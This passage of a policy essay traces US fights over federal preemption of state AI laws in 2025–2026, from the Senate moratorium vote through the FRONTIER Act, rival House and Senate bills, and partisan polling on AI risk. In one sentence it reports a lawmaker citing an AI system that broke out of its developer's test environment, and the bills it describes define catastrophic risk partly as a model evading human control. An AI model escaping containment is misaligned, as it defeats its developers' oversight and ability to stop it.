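Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most vocal Republican critic. On 29 June 2025 she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness, according to Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025).

The exemption applied only to laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", as Cantwell's office quoted it in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids*. More than 130 organisations replied in a joint letter that many of these laws burden AI systems by design. For example, a law that makes a chatbot tell users it is not human burdens only AI, so a company could argue that the exemption didn't cover it.

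The deal came close to testing Leicht's fear that partners would save their own clauses and give up the frontier duties. It exempted laws protecting children and artists but not frontier laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had passed that month. Blackburn initially accepted those terms. Common Sense Media and the joint letter rejected them, but their published objection was that the protection for children's laws would not work. It is not known whether the objectors would still have rejected the deal if that protection had been effective. Some other partners had reason to keep opposing the deal anyway, because it did not exempt laws on automation and jobs.

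Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday. She said in a statement that the text could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk, *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*). She then approached Cantwell about a joint amendment to remove the moratorium altogether (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*). Before dawn on 1 July, the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025).

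### Who moved Republican votes

The final count makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and Mowshowitz relays policy analyst Neil Chilson's account that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face once the provision was going to lose. According to Mowshowitz, Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, was opposing every amendment.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson already firmly opposed the moratorium. While Blackburn supported the compromise, those three and the Democrats would have had 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, her vote and that of Susan Collins of Maine raised the likely total to 52. Cruz said afterwards that the deal would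 have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it.

IAPP thinks the joint letter changed her mind, while Transformer reports that the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. Both accounts can be true, because the letter identified a flaw in the text and angry conservatives made that flaw politically risky to ignore.

Most of the other pressure on Republicans also came from their own side. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators, and says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter. Giovanni Capriglione, the sponsor of Texas's AI law, took his objections to Senator John Cornyn and Cruz's staff. Thierer, who was on the losing side, told the Associated Press that many Republicans' hostility to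 large technology companies was "the differentiating factor".

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credits the moratorium's defeat to pressure from groups ranging from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals (CalMatters, 2025). But Democrats were united against the moratorium anyway, so groups with influence only among Democrats probably changed few votes. The coalition's breadth helped mainly by bringing in people whom Republican senators listened to.

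Cruz tried to discredit the coalition as left-wing. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) report that he blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI", and did not mention the Republican officials who had opposed him. The accusation did not win back the votes he needed. Conservatives could dismiss it because they had their own spokespeople and reasons, and opposing the moratorium did not commit them to anything the civil rights groups wanted. The episode shows that Republicans will sometimes vote the same way as left-wing groups on AI, but not that they would campaign with them under a shared name.

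Frontier AI laws benefited even though they were not the main subject. Under Cruz's terms, California and New York might have had to choose between federal money and the laws they enacted later that year. That choice would have given them a strong reason to hesitate before enacting the laws, though a rich state could have refused the money.

### The defence bill and Trump's order

That autumn, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that they wanted to block rules in New York and California. New York's RAISE Act was then awaiting Governor Hochul's decision.

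Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Some drafts contained a narrow set of federal standards, so the industry was no longer asking only to remove state laws without replacing them. But members of the defence committees resisted, and Senate leader John Thune said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, and the final text omitted it.

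Trump had again described state laws as a source of "Woke AI", in a post quoted by the conservative outlet The Washington Stand in *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). The outlet nevertheless credited Republicans with stopping the provision. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes an alliance of child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. They all opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws without strong federal rules.

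Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny those states some of the remaining broadband money.
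- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on states not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The order also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. This could directly affect California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties.

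In the order, Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would not override lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the government's own use of AI. State laws on frontier AI were not exempted. Like the Blackburn–Cruz deal, the order was meant to protect the most popular state laws while leaving rules on catastrophic risk open to being overridden.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal move to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

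### Preemption in exchange for child safety

By June 2026, Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that included preemption. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* that the package would have blocked state AI regulation for three years in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and age-verification requirements. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, and the NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over AI copies of their voice and appearance.

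This was less of a reversal than it appears, because Blackburn had said in 2025 that states should keep their powers until Congress passed KOSA and a privacy law. But she and Cantwell, the two lead sponsors of the 99–1 amendment, were now on opposite sides. Cantwell saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy" (Casper, 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*).

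The package does little to support the claim that AI ethics advocates make bills sprawl. The White House wanted preemption, which had failed twice in other bills, and offered measures on popular causes in return. Many advocates for those causes didn't want the trade. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that children's groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and that White House officials disagreed about how many laws to override.

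Each part of the package had its own opponents:

| Part | Main supporters | Who resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year block on state AI laws | The White House | Children's groups, Cantwell and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal |
| KOSA with a duty of care | Blackburn, Blumenthal and many other senators | House Republicans, who left the duty out of their version, and free-speech advocates |
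| NO FAKES Act | Blackburn and the Democratic senator Chris Coons | Cruz, who objected in September on free-speech grounds |
| Age verification | Republicans on the Commerce Committee | Free-speech groups, and Democrats who voted against a bill on pornography sites |

This supports one part of the argument against package bills, because each added subject gave someone else a reason to object. The objections came even though the administration and a senior Republican were assembling the package, which contained no known duties for frontier developers.

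Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July and did not endorse the package. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, cites competing work in the House as one reason for hesitation. The House had passed a weaker set of children's bills, and two of its members were drafting a separate AI framework. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

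On 5 August the Commerce Committee took up children's bills separately from the proposed block on state AI laws. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that it approved four by voice vote: KOSA, a bill on parental control of chatbots, one on children's privacy when using chatbots, and one to study the risks of AI toys. The committee also voted 15–13 for a bill on age checks for pornography sites, but that bill needed another vote because too few members attended in person.

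Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that Senator Dan Sullivan withdrew a small amendment to KOSA on advertising for mental health services because the committee's leaders wanted a clean bill. The Leadership Conference's technology centre and seven other groups complained that the bills contained no enforceable federal rules on AI discrimination or transparency. The bills also placed no duties on frontier AI developers, so neither camp got its main demand.

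Separating the bills did not guarantee success. KOSA passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but died in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act in June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but Cruz alone blocked it.

### From blocking a bill to writing one

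The campaign fits Leicht's distinction between stopping a bill and writing one, because opponents could fight the moratorium even though they had no shared alternative to it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the states handling most other matters. Cantwell wanted a national framework that also protected consumers. The Leadership Conference wanted comprehensive safeguards before Congress overrode any state laws.

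Mowshowitz draws a similar distinction and adds one about honesty. He thinks it is fair to attack a bad bill with every sound objection, even ones the speaker cares little about, but that supporters of a good bill should emphasise why they really want it. A reader of his post questioned this, commenting that the naive lesson of the story is to add other people's causes to a bill and build a giant coalition. The 2025 campaign can't support that lesson, because its members never had to put all their causes into one bill.

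Cooperation may still have brought some members closer to AI safety advocates' demands. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, asked Trump to have AI models vetted before release. Bannon had previously warned mostly about lost jobs. The alliance's objection to preemption without strong federal rules also applied to the House draft released in June. That draft would override some state laws for three years, and a safety group called it inadequate (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

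Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Democratic leaders will be able to keep another moratorium off the floor without Republican help, but to pass federal AI rules they will normally still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

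## Frontier AI bills in Congress in 2026

Six members of the House of Representatives, led by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed federal rules for frontier AI twice in 2026. They released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a package bill, on 4 June and introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered only frontier AI, on 23 July. The second bill won over several critics of the first, mostly because it overrode fewer state laws, not because it dropped the sections on schools and jobs. Neither bill had become law by early December.

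### What the draft contained

The draft ran to 269 pages. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* arranges its 45 sections under four titles: frontier AI governance, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Bullock, who studies the legal side of catastrophic risk, considers five of the sections relevant to that subject:

- $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, which would leave NIST and become a regulator
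- safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports, partly copied from California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million a day
- licensed outside auditors for developers with more than $500 million in revenue
- renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks
- alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards

Bullock called this the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far. The draft's auditors, unlike Illinois's, would have judged whether a company's promises were good enough as well as whether it kept them. CAISI would have licensed the auditors and written rules on their conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and so ruled out documents as cursory as xAI's. The weak point was enforcement, because Bullock found no clear penalty for a company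 whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate.

He also valued the draft as practice for the federal government. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, only federal agencies will have the money and expertise to regulate it, and they can't acquire that expertise in a few months.

Of the draft's 45 sections, 22 concerned education and work. These would have funded research on teaching about AI in schools, created up to eight "Centers of AI Excellence" at community and technical colleges, and required the Labor Department to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. Other sections would have increased penalties for fraud, commissioned a review of liquid cooling in data centres, and given researchers access to shared computing power. The draft would also have required a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to restrict speech,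 a common Republican concern.

Most of these additions created duties for federal agencies rather than businesses. The clearest exception was a rule for employers planning a mass layoff. They already have to give 60 days' notice, and the draft would also have required them to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses it caused.

Obernolte and Trahan took much of this from other people's bills. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's provisions on cybersecurity, education, fraud and other subjects include some from several bills that already had bipartisan sponsors. One was a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which a Senate committee had approved in 2024 after Cruz's amendment. The sponsors therefore widened the text themselves, and they included nothing on discrimination or children's chatbots, so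 AI ethics advocates are hardly responsible for its length.

### Three years without state laws on model development

In exchange for the federal rules, the bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill with preemption. Trahan, who had favoured stricter oversight, wrote that the announcement of Mythos persuaded her to support the bill.

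The draft left in place laws on the use or deployment of AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed it, said that states could still protect children, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). But developing a model is hard to separate from deploying it. A state may set rules for how a chatbot treats children, and the company that operates the chatbot may be able to comply only by retraining the model.

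Bullock expects courts to look more at a law's effect than its wording. He compares the draft with a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs treated inhumanely, but the Supreme Court overturned the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, he thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's TRAIGA, Colorado's new law on automated decisions and California's AB 2013 on training data. It might also have overridden child-safety laws such as Idaho's.

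Nobody could be sure whether the draft would override state frontier laws, because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". DLA Piper thought it could override those of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said that laws like Illinois's would survive.

Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block future state laws. States have found it far easier than Congress to pass frontier rules, and he expects them to pass stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. Blocking those laws might have left the country with the rules of 2026 indefinitely. That outcome is less certain because the preemption clause would have expired after three years, though Congress could have renewed it. Even without renewal, three years is a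 long time in AI development.

He also objected on political grounds, because child safety laws have powerful supporters and he saw no sense in overriding those laws for a bill that offered their supporters nothing.

### Were safety groups bound by their allies?

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment".

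AI safety groups joined in, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the advertisements ignored the draft's frontier rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht liked the draft, and he blames two tactical decisions for the reaction. First, AI safety groups expected state laws and growing public concern to bring better offers, so they thought it made sense to defeat a premature one. Second, they had committed to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Most of its members, such as unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models, so AI safety groups that accepted the trade would have broken with their partners.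 Leicht worries that such commitments will lead the movement's champions to behave "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

He did not think the draft would have passed anyway. He was more concerned about the effect on other politicians. A lawmaker who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with AI safety groups about copyright or economic policy might want to try out an unusual compromise, but could reasonably decide to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan.

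Leicht says that AI safety groups turned down frontier duties here to keep their coalition partners. In his earlier essays, he had warned of a different kind of dilution, in which partners would drop the frontier duties to save their own clauses.

A comment from one of those partners supports him. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state laws on children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return". The draft offered licensed auditors and a funded federal regulator for frontier AI. If Haworth counts these measures as nothing, she is unlikely to make sacrifices for them.

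But AI safety groups also had reasons that didn't depend on their allies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said he appreciated a serious attempt from both parties, but states should continue to lead. An organisation that cared only about catastrophic risk could hold the same view, because states have passed many more frontier bills than Congress has. Bullock, who judged the draft largely by its effect on catastrophic risk, also opposed passing it unchanged.

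Bullock's analysis explains the opposition better than Leicht's, because it shows that the draft had a serious defect even for someone with no coalition to maintain. Leicht's account better explains the advertisements. ARI could have warned about losing future frontier laws, but it chose a message about murders and school shootings. It may have done so to please allies, or because it thought that message would move voters in Massachusetts.

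Bullock thought that most AI safety advocates, and other opponents such as child-safety groups, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly overrode only the state frontier laws it replaced. But Leicht doubted that the alliance would accept any deal that traded preemption for narrow safety rules. Obernolte and Trahan soon proposed something close to Bullock's version.

### The FRONTIER Act

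The new bill has nine sections, all about catastrophic risk from frontier models. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors describe it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework, so the sections on schools and jobs may return in other bills. The main changes were these:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
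|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier AI, education, work, fraud, cybersecurity, research | Frontier AI |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the very largest developers |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal AI law | No protection |
| State laws overridden | Those regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
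| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The bill divides developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It needs a safety framework and an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. For "very large" developers, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending. They must also pay a licensed body to judge continuously whether their precautions are adequate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis of the bill, estimates that about five companies qualify.

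The tiers close part of a gap in the June draft, whose heaviest duties depended on revenue alone. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on training but had no revenue would now have to report incidents and describe its models. It still would not need a framework or an audit until its three-year revenue passed $50 million.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Leicht's earlier warning about outdated thresholds applies here too.

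The bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as Illinois's does, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

Licensed auditors would then apply a cost-benefit test. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. For example, on a simple reading, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. A stricter law might prohibit a 1% chance of disaster on that scale, whatever the benefits.

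The most important addition is the power to stop a model. An order could cover development and internal use as well as public release, so it would reach models still in testing, which the EU's rules may not. The process has three stages:

1. The commerce secretary decides provisionally that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and can restrict it for 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
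2. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
3. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

A licensed auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the secretary within 72 hours. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This might prevent a repeat of what happened in June, when an unpublished letter took Anthropic's models offline.

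### How the critics responded

The preemption clause now covers roughly the state rules that the bill would replace. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It does not cover laws that protect minors, laws on the use and deployment of AI, or states' rules for their own purchases.

This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes the change to the narrower preemption. Public Knowledge is only one organisation, and Trahan's office had reason to publicise its support, but its change of position is hard to reconcile with the idea that broad alliances cannot accept any preemption in exchange for frontier rules. The new terms were easier for such groups to accept because the bill no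 longer touched the laws they cared about most. AI safety advocates would mainly be giving up their own state laws.

People who work on frontier AI mostly welcomed the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* collects praise for the bill, so it leaves out outright opponents, but it includes some earlier critics. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it would be difficult to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it meaningfully better than the draft but thought important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted states to keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready. Leicht thought the bill was worth fighting for.

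ARI gave the most detailed criticism. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the changes but objected to several remaining features:

- *Timing.* State laws would lose their force at once, while the federal system of licensed auditors would take years to build.
- *Permanence.* The preemption clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.
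- *Reach.* Loose drafting might let the clause override laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI.
- *Release decisions.* A company with a strong incentive to release a risky model would do its own cost-benefit analysis first.
- *Whistleblowers.* Employees would have no protected way to report violations.

If the bill became law on 1 June 2027, the first safety frameworks and audits would not be due until 1 June 2028. On ARI's reading, the three state laws would not apply to developers during that year either, and Illinois's audits might never begin.

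The lack of whistleblower protection is a modest loss. Bullock had already criticised the June version for covering only employees who reported a breach of federal law. It would not have protected an engineer who reported a legal but dangerous experiment. He prefers a separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

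These objections all concern catastrophic risk or the reach of preemption, and ARI could have made nearly all of them without any allies. They are better evidence of its priorities than the advertisements. When the sponsors changed the bill, ARI stopped attacking them and asked for further changes.

The groups that held out for a better offer got one within seven weeks. Pressure from critics was one cause, since ARI and Trahan's office both say the revisions answered their concerns. Events also helped, and in the week the bill was introduced, Houchin pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Some changes might have come without hostile advertisements, because the sponsors had published a draft in order to revise it. The improvement weakens Leicht's argument against rejecting the first deal, although the better bill can protect people only if it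 passes.

### What dropping the other subjects achieved

Removing the workforce and education sections had no visible effect on support in the House. All six members who had backed the draft sponsored the narrow bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no others. One of the six might have left if those sections had attracted support, or someone might have joined if they had put members off. But the sample is only six people who were already working together, and the sponsors changed the preemption clause at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

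In public, critics of the June draft complained about preemption, while supporters of the July bill praised its narrower preemption, its auditors and its focus on a few companies. Neither side said much about the money for schools or the labour statistics. In this case, the added subjects neither defeated the frontier duties nor helped them much. The preemption clause, which caused most of the trouble, was a concession to industry and to Republicans who wanted one national standard.

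A shorter bill may still have an easier route through Congress. The June draft would have involved many committees because it gave instructions to the Labor Department, the Energy Department, the Census Bureau and several science agencies. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, according to LegiScan.

By September, neither committee had acted on the FRONTIER Act. Even committee approval would not have guaranteed progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. A lack of floor time was therefore holding back many kinds of AI bills.

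### Two versions in November

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act.

The SAFE AI Act would also cover only frontier AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The proposal differs from the July FRONTIER Act mainly in how it treats the states. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could pass stronger laws. That would meet the objection that Bullock, ARI and Steinhauser all raised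 in some form.

Opposition to preemption extends beyond the left, as Maloy's support shows. She wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, as the Republican governors did in 2025. But other supporters of frontier rules want preemption. Obernolte, Houchin and the California Democrat Scott Peters have argued for a national standard in place of 50 sets of state rules. Large developers have lobbied for one too, but the SAFE AI Act would give them new duties without removing the existing state ones.

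By November the House had two bipartisan proposals covering only frontier AI. Both left out bias, jobs and children, but their sponsors, who all wanted to regulate catastrophic risk, still disagreed about how much power states should have. Beyer was still asking experts and committees for advice on the legislative text.

### Stricter proposals in the Senate

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill for mandatory testing at the Energy Department, is more forceful. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The penalty for deploying a system without complying would be at least $1 million a day, which is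 the maximum for most violations under the FRONTIER Act.

Developers would have to take part in the tests, but the bill does not set a score that models must reach. It is partly meant to give Congress evidence for permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. It would also have to study whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and how the government might prevent or manage that, including through nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group focused on extinction risk, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for taking superintelligence seriously.

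Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, warned that testing before release is not enough and that the government also needs reports when things go wrong afterwards. The House bills would require such reports.

The bill's opening statement, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), raises concerns about civil liberties and labour markets, but the bill would impose duties only on frontier developers. This is one way to acknowledge coalition partners' concerns without regulating every employer that uses hiring software.

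In September 2026, senators on the Commerce Committee were also discussing a duty of care for AI developers and giving the government power to block models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. No such bill had become law by early December.

The strictness of these proposals is a more likely obstacle than their breadth. State lawmakers and governors repeatedly removed duties of care from AI bills, and the White House ruled out using its June order to create a licensing requirement. A law that forces companies to hand over model weights, or lets officials block a release, would go further than SB 53. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also offers developers no relief from state laws in return. This assessment is inferred from how other bills fared.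 The midterm elections also left little time for any contested bill that autumn.

### Prospects under a Democratic Congress

All of these sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January 2027, when Democrats will choose the committee chairs. This helps Trahan in one respect, because she sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had the FRONTIER Act before it.

However, her party may not want her version. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation. House Democrats had set up a panel to prepare AI policies in case they won the majority, and the panel rejected the June draft. This suggests that it will be harder to win support for preemption in the new House, and that the SAFE AI Act's approach to the states may be more attractive.

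Unions, children's groups and civil rights organisations helped to defeat preemption, and they will have their own requests for an AI bill. Democratic leaders will also be tempted to add those requests, a temptation that Obernolte and Trahan largely resisted in July. Adding them could make a bill easier to pass in the House but lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

A bill without preemption may also struggle to get Trump's signature, since his December 2025 order called for a federal law that overrides state rules. The FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption clause therefore has some bargaining value, because it lets Republicans claim a national standard on catastrophic risk while leaving states' laws on children and consumers in place. AI safety advocates would have to decide whether new federal powers are worth losing the three state laws they have already won and any stronger ones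 that might follow.

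## Polls, cross-party campaigns and election spending

A federal frontier AI bill will need votes from both parties in 2027, so AI safety advocates have good reason to watch whether voters are dividing along party lines over catastrophic risk. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. The gap was fairly new, and the polls provide little evidence that broad campaigns caused it.

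### A gap between the parties

In late September AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The parties agreed more about what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Democrats gave more weight to environmental harm, and Republicans to competition with countries such as China.

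Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about catastrophe more directly, and 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, though 38% chose "very concerned". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much question design matters. Many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey, but all five found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

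Earlier polls mostly found smaller gaps between the parties. They include a Pew survey reposted in Progressive Review's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison study (2026), a YouGov survey on technology in general and a YouGov (2026) poll on the pace of AI. The first September figure below comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

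| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
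| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

Some of the apparent widening may come from differences in the questions' wording. The two questions about pace are the most similar, and on those the gap grew from 5 points to 22 in about four months, though different pollsters asked them.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence on extinction because it compares views over time. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

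This is partisan sorting, but not quite the kind critics of broad coalitions predicted, because conservative concern about extinction held steady through the 2025 campaign against the moratorium and the cross-party declaration of March 2026. Both efforts had prominent right-wing members, though, so the figures don't show how an alliance with the left alone would have affected that concern.

The president's position may explain more, and could do so even if voters hadn't noticed who was in which coalition. Pew had found Republicans more concerned than Democrats since 2021, mostly while Biden was in office, and the difference disappeared after Trump returned. Trump has also argued against slowing AI development, which might be why fewer Republicans told AP-NORC in September that it was moving too fast.

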